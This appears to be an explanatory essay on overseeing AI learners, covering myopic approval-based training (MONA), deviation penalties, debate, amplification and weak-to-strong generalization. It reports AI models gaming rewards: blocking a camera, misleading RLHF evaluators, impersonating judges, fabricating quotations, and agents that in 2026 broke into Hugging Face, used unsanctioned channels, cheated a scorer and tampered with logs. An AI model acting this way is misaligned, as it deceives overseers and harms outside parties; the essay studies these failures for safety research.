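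The third method shows that a better forecast can be less safe. If the overseer of the loan model asked a prediction market how well each summary would do, some traders might notice the hidden nationality and bet on a high score. The overseer would see only the price, and would approve of the hack without knowing it. (Expert assistance for the overseer raises wider questions, because the overseer then has to trust the assistants.)

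Filan generalized from this case that the danger comes from an overseer who can tell that an action will lead to a high score but not that the way of getting it is bad. An overseer who doesn't foresee the high score won't reward the hack, and one who foresees both the score and how the agent would get it will disapprove. Lindner agreed, but thought that someone who forecasts by imagining the steps would rarely foresee the score without seeing that the method is bad.

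Filan thought an overseer might often be able to predict a result without knowing how it will come about when an agent sets up something that pursues goals on its own, such as a company or another program. The overseer may correctly predict that the company will make money, for example, but have no idea how. Banning such steps would be difficult because many ordinary actions, including asking a friend for help, set something else to work on a goal. Lindner answered that an overseer who approves of the company because it will make money is again basing approval on the final score. He had no general method for avoiding this.

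The order of the six methods is based on argument rather than measurement. The experiments on loans include only two of them, and the researchers left others to measure how quickly safety falls and performance rises along the scale.

### How long a step should be

MONA prevents hacks that take several steps, so its protection depends on what counts as a step. For a chatbot, a natural step is one reply, and Lindner remarked that developers who train a model on single replies are already doing something close to MONA. For an agent that works on its own all day, a step might be an hour of work, after which the developer checks whether its approach looks sensible.

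A long step gives the agent room both to find better methods and to hack. Lindner recommends the longest step in which the agent could neither cause a catastrophe nor set up something irreversible. The paper also requires that the overseer be able to judge the whole step accurately. Such a step may be long for a weak agent, but nobody knows how short it would have to be for a very capable one.

Designers can also keep the step fixed and lengthen the horizon. With M-step myopia, the agent maximises

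*discounted immediate rewards over the next M steps + approval of what it does after them*

Rewards beyond the horizon have no influence on the agent, whereas ordinary discounting only makes distant rewards smaller. On the camera board, a longer horizon made cheating more frequent. On modified boards where blocking the camera took two or three boxes, agents could have a longer horizon before they began to cheat. In practice, designers don't know how many steps the shortest hack takes, so they have to guess low.

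A longer horizon doesn't always bring more reward either. The paper gives an example in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. This would happen if the rewards were 1, −10 and 100 on one path and −1, 10 and −100 on the other. The first path has the higher total after one step, the second after two, and the first after all three. For the same reason, Farquhar and colleagues could not prove that a horizon of M steps rules out every hack longer than M.

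Approval costs money because somebody has to consider each step. Lindner thought this cost probably outweighed what MONA saves in computation. Faster learning may offset part of it, since rewarding good first steps leads the agent to practise from better positions. In January 2025 the team did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, except where even rare hidden failures would be intolerable, because they thought developers could still monitor and correct those systems.

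### Ngo's objections

In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued against myopic training, partly because it doesn't prevent manipulation. An overseer decides whether to approve an action by imagining what will follow and judging the imagined result, and that judgement can be wrong in the same way as a judgement of the real result. In his example, an overseer reads the first paragraph of a book an AI is writing, imagines a book that will sell well, and approves, without realising that the finished book would be propaganda for AI. The AI earns approval for each paragraph that brings the propaganda closer, even though it is trained to maximise approval for only one paragraph at a time.

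Lindner concedes that a policy of this kind could get the highest possible score under MONA, but he thinks training is unlikely to find it. The early steps of a hack usually look strange, and a strange step gets slightly less reward than a normal one. Filan replied with a deliberately far-fetched story in which an AI that makes chemicals happens to produce one that leaves its overseer pleasantly dazed. The overseer predicts that they will rate the chemical well, so they rate it well now. Each slightly stronger version immediately gets a little more reward, and Lindner accepted that his argument fails in this story. They disagree about how often the first step of a real hack would appeal to an overseer for the wrong reasons, and no experiment has measured this.

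Another reply is that the overseer would have to approve every step of a harmful plan separately. Ngo doubts that these approvals would be independent. If the overseer always judges an action by where it seems to lead, one mistaken belief about the outcome raises the rating of every step towards it.

Ngo's second objection is that myopic training can hurt performance, because a person has to judge which actions deserve credit and will often get it wrong. When an agent sends an email, for example, the overseer has to say at once whether it was a good one. In ordinary training, the overseer can wait for the answer and reward that, and the algorithm assigns credit to the earlier actions. The overseer could also watch the whole episode before rating each action, which Ngo calls "semi-myopia". But if the agent's actions have misled the overseer about the result, the overseer will rate all of them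 highly, and the hack returns as it did with the simulated loan decisions.

He also argued that approval and reward are interchangeable in principle. If A(s, a) is the approval of action a in state s, and s′ is the next state, a designer can define the reward

*R(s, a) = A(s, a) − γ × max over a′ of A(s′, a′)*

When an ordinary agent adds up these rewards, the later terms cancel, leaving A(s, a) as the value of each action. The agent therefore behaves exactly like a myopic agent trained on A, so anyone who could give perfect approval could also give perfect reward.

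The mathematics is right, but it applies to perfect feedback, and defenders of approval base their argument on the errors people make. They argue that a small error in a reward can make a disaster worthwhile, which a small error in approval rarely does. In the boat-racing game, someone watching the boat turn away from the course would hardly have approved of the turn. Ngo answers that a watchful designer would notice the circling boat under ordinary training too. He also thinks that, for tasks where nobody knows the best method, people find it much easier to say whether a result is good than whether a step is.

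The disagreement depends on whether an overseer can judge an action without estimating its results. An overseer who knows more than the agent, as Christiano hoped to arrange, may well be able to, since people reject many actions without working out their effects. If the agent knows more, the overseer has to rely on forecasts, and Ngo's objections are stronger. They are strongest against the lower half of the scale of six methods and weakest against an overseer who approves only of steps whose use they understand.

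Both sides accept that short-sighted training may not produce a short-sighted agent. A model can earn approval by reasoning about the distant future, and one of Christiano's main worries was that an agent might pursue goals internally in order to predict its overseer. In a report on AI systems that feign good behaviour to gain power, Carlsmith suggests that training a model towards long-term goals makes ambitions beyond the training episode more likely, even if the episodes are short. MONA removes a reward for such ambitions, but they could still arise in other ways.

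### Approval from a learned overseer

The camera experiments used approval calculated from a perfect solution, which no real overseer has. Heath replaced this approval with a learned estimate. He trained one simple model to predict whether an action belonged to the intended behaviour and another to predict whether it belonged to the cheat, then used the difference between their predictions as approval.

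In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent under perfect approval. Heath notes that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. The run also lasted only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most settings had only one run. Longer training might have restored the lost performance or brought back the cheating. The experiment shows that the method can use learned approval, but it provides very little evidence about how safe that would be.

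In mid-2025 Lindner said a realistic demonstration was the main thing the team had hoped to produce but hadn't. When the team began, language models were too poor at long tasks for this kind of training to get started, but he expected it had since become much easier. He preferred building the best possible agent for a real task and then comparing kinds of approval to designing another toy problem.

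Filan proposed an experiment to measure directly how far a learner could surpass its overseer. He suggested training a Go program one move at a time, with approval taken from the position estimates of a program that plays like a strong amateur. Because Go has an exact score, any shortfall against an ordinarily trained program would be due entirely to the overseer's limited foresight. Lindner thought it was a good experiment, and one that a graduate student with enough computing power could run.

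## How much good, and how much harm, lies beyond what people can foresee?

Filan's proposed Go experiment has not been run yet, so the best evidence on how much a learner loses under a foresight limit comes from game-playing programs built between 2016 and 2022 for other purposes. These programs are long out of date, but their true reward is known.

### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a Go program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. Google estimated that the chance of a human playing AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game was 1 in 10,000.

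An agent held close to human play would almost never make such a move. Suppose the reward is the probability of winning, and a move this rare raises it from 50 to 55 per cent. With a KL penalty of strength β = 0.1, the odds of playing the move rise by a factor of exp(0.05/0.1), about 1.65, so the agent still plays it less than twice in 10,000 opportunities. Getting the agent to play it half the time would require lowering β to about 0.0054. But at that strength, the agent would almost always choose an equally rare move whose chance of winning it overestimated by 10 percentage points. A designer can therefore allow moves like this only by trusting the program's judgement of moves that people hardly ever make.

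Lee's 78th move in the fourth game also had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played, according to Google, and it won him the game. A deviation penalty would penalise the two moves equally. An overseer as good as Lee might well have approved move 78 in advance, since Lee chose it. The figure reflects what people usually do, but the best players can see the point of very unusual moves. Foresight approval from a strong overseer should therefore forgo less benefit than a penalty based on habit.

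### Learning Go without human games

One famous move can't show how much strength a program would lose over a whole game. AlphaGo Zero gives a better idea, because it began with random play and learned only from games against itself. For comparison, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to predict the moves in human games, then tested both networks on games between professionals.

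| Network | Professional moves predicted | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-taught for 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-taught for 40 days, larger network | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The self-taught program was beating the human-trained one within 24 hours of starting to learn. Its network was worse at guessing what professionals would play, but it made smaller errors about who would win. (The researchers gave little weight to predicting the winner when they trained the other network, so that part of the comparison is uneven.)

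The larger self-taught network matched the professionals' choices only three percentage points less often than the imitator did. A program can therefore play far better than people while agreeing with them nearly as often as a good imitator does.

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. Much of that margin may have come from a better network design, which added about 1,200 Elo points in a separate comparison. A player who is 200 Elo points ahead wins about 75 per cent of games. AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison, because it used the same design and learning method but started from human games. AlphaGo Zero reached a rating of 5,185 against Master's 4,858 and won their match by 89 games to 11.

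The gap of 327 points is a rough estimate of how much human data weakened the program. It may overstate the effect, because Master also used features that people had designed by hand. It may also understate how much a deviation penalty would weaken a program, because Master only started from human play and could then move away from it. DeepMind (2017) explained the new program's strength by saying that it was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". Removing that constraint was safe in Go because the program's 4.9 million practice games, played over three days, hurt no one, and the rules scored every game correctly.

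### Searching close to human play

Other researchers kept their programs near human play because they wanted programs that people could understand and work with. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, started with networks that imitate human players and added a search that tries out possible continuations before choosing a move. They adjusted how strongly the imitation networks influenced the search. This kind of search approximately maximises expected reward minus a KL penalty for departing from the human policy.

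The table shows how often each program's first choice matched the move a person actually played. The chess figures are for players rated about 1100 and about 1900, and the Go figures are for professionals.

| Pull towards the imitator | Chess, 1100 | Chess, 1900 | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator alone, no search | 51.1% | 53.2% | 57.8% |
| 10 (strong) | 51.2% | 53.6% | 58.1% |
| 5 | 51.3% | 54.0% | 58.3% |
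| 2 | 50.8% | 54.3% | 58.5% |
| 1 | 49.5% | 53.8% | 58.1% |
| 0.5 (weak) | 47.4% | 52.4% | 57.1% |

At moderate settings, the search made the program both more human and much stronger. In chess and Go, it won more than 85 per cent of its games against the imitator alone. Both improvements are possible because the imitator copies people poorly. The strongest chess imitator plays hundreds of Elo points below the people it learned from, probably because they plan ahead and it doesn't. Some apparent departures from the baseline therefore bring the program closer to the trusted policy, which is the people's actual play. This explanation also fits the finding that the best setting for predicting stronger players had a weaker pull towards the imitator, which gave the search more influence.

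Beating an imitator is a weak test of strength, though. Jacob and colleagues didn't play their chess and Go programs against engines that ignore human play, so their results don't show how much strength a program loses at the highest level by staying close to how people play. AlphaGo Zero's results suggest that the loss is considerable.

### Why cooperation changes the answer

Diplomacy gave a different result. In this board game, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. All players write down their orders and reveal them together, and a unit can support another player's move. Winning without help is hard. In the version studied, players can't send messages, so they have to signal cooperation through their moves. In a draw, the players split one point in proportion to the square of the number of centres each holds, so an average player scores about 14.3 per cent.

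Jacob and colleagues gave their program a KL penalty of strength λ for departing from an imitator of human players. With λ at 0.1, the program predicted human moves about as well as the imitator did and scored 1.4 times as many points. With λ at 0.001, it predicted human moves better and won more points than search without a penalty. In a mixed pool of programs, it scored 32.9 per cent, compared with 31.3 per cent for search without the penalty and 7.9 per cent for the imitator. The lead over unpenalised search is only about one and a half times its standard error, so the penalty may have made little difference there, but it clearly didn't lower the score much.

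In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) then used the penalty during training as well. Their program, Diplodocus, learned by playing against itself on the assumption that players vary in how closely they follow human habits. The researchers ran 200 games, 50 for each of four programs. In each game, one program played six people, none of whom knew which player was the program. In all, 62 people took part.

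| Program | How it used human play | Score against people | Score against other programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | trained with a stronger pull towards human play | 27% ± 4 | 28% ± 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | the same, with a weaker pull for some players | 26% ± 4 | 29% ± 1 |
| BRBot | learned the best reply to a human imitator | 23% ± 4 | 18% ± 1 |
| DORA | not at all | 13% ± 3 | 13% ± 1 |

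(The margins are one standard error.)

DORA had learned Diplomacy from scratch, much as AlphaGo Zero learned Go, and an earlier version was superhuman in a two-player form of the game. Against six people, DORA did slightly worse than an average player. Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best humans, or clearly better than BRBot in the human games. A contractor also ended about 80 of the early games too soon. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is large enough to remain despite these problems.

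In a two-player contest where one side's gain is the other's loss, perfect self-play leads to a strategy that doesn't lose on average, whatever the opponent does. Self-play has no such guarantee when the players must cooperate. Two cars can drive safely if both keep left or both keep right, so a program that practises only with copies of itself may settle on either side. If it settles on the left and then joins people who drive on the right, it will crash, even though keeping left worked with its copies. In such a task, whether an action is good depends partly on people's habits, so departing from those habits can in itself lower the true reward.

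Still, Diplodocus benefited more from expecting human behaviour than from copying it. When it chose its own orders, λ was usually only 0.0001, so the penalty for an action to which the imitator gave a 1 in 10,000 chance was less than 0.001 points. Its model of the other players allowed that they might be far more conventional. Its search also considered at most 30 likely actions for each player, so it would probably never have considered a brilliant action that its network rated very unlikely.

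The score was correct in these games, so the deviation penalty had no bad reward to guard against. The games show only how staying close to human play affects performance when the reward is right. It greatly reduced performance in top-level Go and probably improved it in Diplomacy, which depends on human partners. A program that books meetings or drives in traffic is more like a Diplomacy player in this respect, while one that searches for a proof is more like AlphaGo Zero.

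### Foreseeing a result and checking it

An overseer may not be able to foresee a plan's value but may easily check its result. A Go player who sees no point in a move can still count the score at the end. Foresight approval doesn't use that later check, so it gives up the most value where good plans look no better than bad ones in advance and results are easy to verify.

Suppose one plan in 100 solves a problem, and the overseer can't tell beforehand which one. An agent that follows the overseer's forecast succeeds 1 per cent of the time. If the agent can try 500 plans and a program checks each result, it finds at least one solution with a probability of 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99 per cent. But the check must rarely accept a bad plan. If it wrongly accepts one bad plan in 100, nearly half of the accepted plans will be bad, compared with about 1 per cent if it wrongly accepts one in 10,000.

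Mathematics in 2026 came close to this favourable case. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents ten results, each solving or making substantial progress on a long-standing open problem. It followed the publication in May of an AI-generated disproof of the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Anthropic and Google have also reported advances, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026).

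According to OpenAI, quoted in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, an internal version of Astra found the solutions, and people used the same model to write them up. The model then translated each argument into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A human reader can therefore have good reason to believe the result without foreseeing that the approach will work, or even following the whole argument.

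According to OpenAI's text, finding the ten solutions cost roughly $2,000 in total, while the programmer Willison (2026) gives less than $2,000 for each. Even the higher figure is small for problems that, according to OpenAI as quoted by Willison, had seen no progress on the main result "for at least a decade". Willison also points out that OpenAI did not say how many problems it spent as much on but failed to solve. Including those failures could make the cost per solution much higher, and nobody can calculate a success rate from the ten successes alone.

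The results show that a foresight limit could rule out valuable discoveries, but they don't measure how many. Mathematicians had failed to find these proofs, but an expert might still have seen the promise of each step once somebody proposed it, and approved the whole route in advance. Researchers could test this with the model's narration of its thinking, which OpenAI released for each problem. They could show specialists the early steps of an attempt, mixed with steps from failed attempts, and ask which ones look worth pursuing. If the specialists did no better than chance, requiring them to foresee a step's value before approving it would have lost most of these results.

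Not every proof is easy to check. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about a set of ten research-level problems, says that the correctness of such proofs "is hard to establish without expert review". Lean removes much of that work, but somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem, because a perfect proof of the wrong statement is another way to score well on a proxy.

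Proofs are also unusually safe to test, because a wrong one does no damage while a computer checks it. People may have to try a new medical treatment or a change to a power grid to find out whether it works, and it may do harm before they find out. The case for relying on foresight is much stronger in such cases, even when the final result would be easy to measure.

### When people approve of wrong answers

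Human judgement can also let harm through, including when people look at finished work. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested this with reading questions and programming problems. Evaluators had a few minutes to decide whether each answer was correct. After reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the models convinced people more often but weren't better at the tasks. Of every 100 wrong answers, evaluators accepted about 24 more than before on the reading questions and 18 more on the programming problems.

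The researchers also trained models on a perfect reward, given only for correct answers to the reading questions and for programs that passed every test on the programming problems. The models became more accurate, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading questions, the reward didn't depend on how well the models explained their answers, so evaluators often found the explanations unconvincing and marked the answers "unsure".

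So in the same tasks, people accepted errors that sounded right and failed to recognise real improvements. An agent trained on their approval would tend to make such errors and get little reward for the improvements.

The evaluators made these mistakes while checking complete answers. Forecasting the value of an unfinished plan is usually harder, so an overseer who gives foresight approval may well make similar mistakes. MONA would not help, because a misleading answer takes only one step. The models are now old and the evaluators were short of time, so the exact rates are weak evidence of how well experts with enough time would judge current systems.

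### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI says this happened during cybersecurity evaluations of several models running with reduced safeguards. The main model was a highly capable research model for internal use. The agents communicated through unauthorised channels, gained access to the internet and reached other organisations' systems, though their tasks called for none of this.

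*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an outside view from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. According to a summary by one of them, Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents in separate test environments shared an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours, the agents had a method of cheating that worked throughout the evaluation. They then spent days working together to make the scoring program accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

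The evaluation had an automatic scorer, similar to the Lean proof checker in mathematics, but the agents could try to deceive the scorer. An easy check is useful only if the agent can't influence the checker. A proof checker on an isolated machine is much easier to protect from such influence than a scorer that shares a network with skilled hacking agents.

Some of this harm was foreseeable. OpenAI's technical report lists related activity before the intrusion, including unexpected communication between agents in May and an outage that agents caused in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. People may have been unable to predict the full sequence, but they had evidence of some of its parts. The failure was at least partly due to inattention, and better foresight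 would not have fixed that unless someone used it.

### Does the advice of January 2025 still hold?

Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for most systems of early 2025, on the assumption that developers could monitor and correct them. The July incident weakens that assumption for agents that work for days with access to computers. Nobody had acted on earlier signs, and the agents carried on for days. Farquhar and colleagues made an exception for settings where even rare hidden failures would be intolerable, and that exception now seems to cover capable cyber agents, whose failures can affect people outside the company.

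It is less clear that MONA would have prevented the break-in. The incident looks like a multi-step hack, because setting up a message board or entering another company's systems brings no reward unless it later helps with the score. An overseer asked to approve those steps would surely have refused. But MONA changes what training rewards, and the agents broke in during an evaluation. If ordinary training had taught them to take long detours towards a score, MONA might have kept them from learning this, but it might have made no difference if the behaviour had another source. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of such incidents to establish whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced the misbehaviour. METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months.

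The advice therefore needs narrowing. It still seems reasonable for a model that searches for proofs on an isolated machine, where a foresight limit could greatly reduce performance and a failed attempt harms nobody. For long-running agents with access to outside systems, developers now have good reason to test approval-based training. They could also take easier measures that would be worth having whether or not MONA works, such as better isolation and a rule that staff stop an evaluation at the first sign of unauthorised communication.

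A developer deciding whether to impose a foresight limit would need to compare the value it gives up with the harm it prevents. If the limit gives up 5 points per task and a disaster loses a million, the limit is worthwhile only if it prevents more than one disaster per 200,000 tasks. Go gives a rough idea of the value lost, but nothing in the game can go disastrously wrong. The Hugging Face incident shows the harm, but nobody knows how much useful work the agents would have lost under stricter rules. In open-ended work such as running a company, nobody has measured the lost value at all. Because both the true reward and the best achievable result are unknown, a company could lose half of what its agents might have earned without anyone noticing.

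## Can the limit be raised without losing the reference?

How much value a foresight limit gives up depends on the overseer, and overseers can get help. The earlier bound on losses from mistaken approval implies that halving the overseer's largest error halves the most an agent can lose. A developer could also loosen the limit without changing the overseer, by moving the baseline forward during training or making the reward more cautious. Each of these methods requires people to trust something other than the original baseline.

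### Debate in front of a human judge

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a less capable judge decides between them. In foresight approval, one system could argue that a step is useful and the other that it sets up a hack. An overseer who hadn't noticed that a box was blocking the camera might see the problem once the second system pointed it out. The method relies on lies being easier to refute than to tell convincingly.

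Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people in all. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technological developments, taking three turns each of about 100 words. The judges weren't experts, and about half began with a mistaken general view of the topic. They chose between a true and a false statement before the debate and again afterwards. Other judges heard a single adviser argue for the true statement in half the cases and for the false one in the rest.

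| What the judges had | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a group vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate clearly helped the judges, but one-sided advice did not. Even after hearing both sides, a single judge was wrong in more than four cases out of ten, when guessing would be wrong in five. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not help. Their confidence was more informative, since judges who were at least 85 per cent confident were right 75 per cent of the time, but only 28 per cent of judgements were that confident. An overseer who approved steps only at that level of confidence would therefore miss most chances to approve one.

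### When the judge is a weaker model

Training requires far more judgements than people can make, so developers often use a model as the judge. When Carro and colleagues replaced the human judges with models, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent but lowered the accuracy of a small open model, Gemma 3 4B, from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though that drop could be due to chance.

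In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) paired strong models with weaker judges on programming problems and logic puzzles. One strong model proposed an answer, and a critic read it and agreed or disagreed. In three of the five pairings, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher with the critic than with only the proposer's defence. In the other two, the critic made no difference. The critic helped where it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and where the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a developer can check for both conditions before relying on a critic.

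Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, so a single critique may be enough when nobody is training on the result. Where the critic helped, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. For an overseer, accepting fewer wrong answers is more useful than rejecting fewer right ones, because approving a bad step teaches the agent to repeat it, while rejecting a good one only withholds a reward.

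Elasky and colleagues review research in which machine-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, though the critics sometimes invented flaws. Larger models produced work that was harder to criticise but were also better critics. Another study they review compared four kinds of oversight game, and in all of them the overseer succeeded less often as the system it oversaw grew stronger.

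The best format may also depend on the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two advisers work through their disagreement step by step until they agreed. The weakest judges did 6.3 per cent better with this method than with debate, but two stronger ones did 3.7 and 2.8 per cent worse. A weak judge can follow an agreed argument more easily than a dispute, but if both advisers make the same mistake, there is no disagreement to alert the judge to it.

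### Training against a critic

None of these tests shows what happens when the systems learn from the judge's verdicts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to solve mathematics problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as judge. The same model also learned to play a critic. The judge cast eight votes, and each side's reward was its share of them, so six votes for the solver earned it 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results of this training. For comparison, they also trained the solver by rewarding it for matching the correct answers.

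| Training reward | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on the correct answers. It also made training more stable, which probably matters more, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training to avoid a decline in accuracy. Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. By 30 per cent of the way through training, it did so about 90 per cent of the time, and its accuracy later declined. With a critic, accuracy stayed close to its peak.

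However, the critic hacked the judge too. In early runs, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The researchers fixed this by limiting critiques to at most 150 words, which also prevents a critic from properly explaining a subtle error. They think debate training without such limits probably leads to judge hacking by default. With a weaker judge, the critic made up quotations from the solution even under the word limit. In another test, when the critic was rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly, although the same model learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones accurately when that was its only task.

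With debate, people must therefore trust the judge to resist tricks and the rules to stop either side from winning by them. Mathematics is a favourable test because every answer is right or wrong. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive nonsense to be harder to detect in tasks that depend on values or taste, which include most plans an overseer would have to approve.

### Splitting the question into parts

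In iterated amplification, which Paul Christiano and colleagues described in 2018, a person who can't judge a long plan asks several copies of a model smaller questions about it and combines their answers. A new model then learns to give the combined answer directly. The person uses copies of that model to judge harder plans, so in principle each round extends what the person can foresee.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) described earlier research on this method and on debate as mostly theory and toy problems. They also noted that such methods usually rely on special features of a task, such as that it divides into parts or that an answer is easier to check than to find.

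Small errors can add up quickly when a question is split into parts. Suppose a verdict is right only when every part is right, and each part is right 99 per cent of the time. With ten parts, the verdict is right about 90 per cent of the time. Splitting those parts into ten, and then into ten again, gives 1,000 parts and a success rate of about 0.004 per cent. The method therefore needs cross-checks to catch mistakes. People also have to trust that nothing important is lost in the splitting. In Ngo's example of the AI that writes propaganda, each paragraph might pass inspection even though the whole text is propaganda.

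### Learning more than the teacher knows

A learner might also end up with better judgement than the overseer who trained it. Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, studied this by using a weak model in place of the human overseer. First they trained the weak model on correct answers. Then they trained a strong model on the weak model's answers, mistakes included. For comparison, they trained another copy of the strong model on correct answers, and its score served as the ceiling. Their measure of success was

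*performance gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)*

If the teacher scores 60, the student scores 75 and the ceiling is 90, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. A student can beat its teacher because it may have already learned the task in earlier training. The teacher's answers then only need to show it which task to do.

GPT-4, trained on answers from a model at the level of GPT-2, typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. Adding a term that encouraged GPT-4 to be confident in its own predictions raised this to nearly 80 per cent. The method worked poorly for reward models, which is discouraging because a model that gives approval in place of an overseer does a very similar job.

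Those models are long out of date, but later work has also found limits. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), the student did worse than its teacher on 11 of 19 kinds of corrupted image. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found larger gains when teacher and student were closer in size, which is a bad sign for people overseeing something far more capable than themselves. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a theoretical analysis, concludes that the teacher has to be accurate and well calibrated, and that a student trained for too long starts to copy the teacher's mistakes.

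The highest published scores come from AI agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, with two small open models as teacher and student. Two of the researchers spent a week tuning earlier methods and recovered 23 per cent of the gap on a test of chat preferences. The agents recovered 97 per cent in five days, for about $18,000. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method also recovered 94 per cent on mathematics and 47 per cent on coding. But when the team tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, the score improved by only half a point, which could be noise.

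The agents also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually correct, and told the student to choose it and ignore the teacher. The team caught and disqualified this, and Anthropic says people will have to inspect both the results and the methods of such agents. The agents also needed the team's correct labels to make progress, because they could submit predictions as often as they liked and get a score, based on those labels, for how much of the gap they had recovered. If nobody can judge a plan's value, there are no correct labels from which to calculate that score.

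This approach requires people to trust that the student has learned the concept they meant and not their errors. Burns and colleagues warn that their test may be too easy. A future model will probably know human habits of judgement very well, so it could imitate human mistakes more easily than GPT-4 could imitate a small model's. GPT-4 had also read a great deal of human work at the level it was supposed to reach, whereas no one has written examples of superhuman judgement.

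### Teaching the overseer

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried directly to extend what people can foresee. They studied AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and represents each position internally as a long list of numbers. They looked for directions in these numbers that separated the line of play AlphaZero preferred from worse ones. They kept the directions that were missing from human games and that a weaker version of the program could learn from examples. Each of these directions stands for a concept, such as a kind of long-term plan.

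Four grandmasters then solved puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The table shows how often they chose AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0% | 42% |
| Second | 33% | 58% |
| Third | 25% | 42% |
| Fourth | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, and their average score rose from 24 to about 47 per cent, although they did not learn one of the concepts. With only four players and few puzzles, the size of the gain is very uncertain, and some of it may come from practice with this type of puzzle. Still, some of the best players in the world learned to find moves they had been missing. An overseer who learned in this way could understand, and therefore approve, good plans that had previously looked pointless.

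The study counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice, so people have to trust AlphaZero as a teacher. That trust is reasonable in chess, where AlphaZero has proved its strength by winning games. But a system that taught its overseers to admire a reward hack would produce the same rising scores. People would need an independent way to check lessons from a system that helps to run a company before relying on them.

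### Moving the baseline

A fixed baseline holds a learner back more as the learner improves. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this the "stale reference model problem". As the model moves away from its reference, the KL penalty grows until it dominates training and prevents further improvement. The obvious remedy is to update the reference. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) describes two ways of doing this in methods that train directly on people's preferences. A hard update replaces the baseline with the current model after a set number of steps. A soft update blends the two models' parameters:

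*new baseline = α × current model + (1 − α) × old baseline*

With α at 0.1, the original baseline's share of the blend falls below 1 per cent after 44 updates.

The 2024 experiments supported updating the reference, as did Ackermann and colleagues' later experiments with resetting it. A moving baseline can also be safer for training than none. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) cites evidence that a model without a reference easily degenerates because it gives some answers extreme probabilities. But stable training does not ensure that the learner stays near a trusted policy, and every update weakens the guarantee about that policy.

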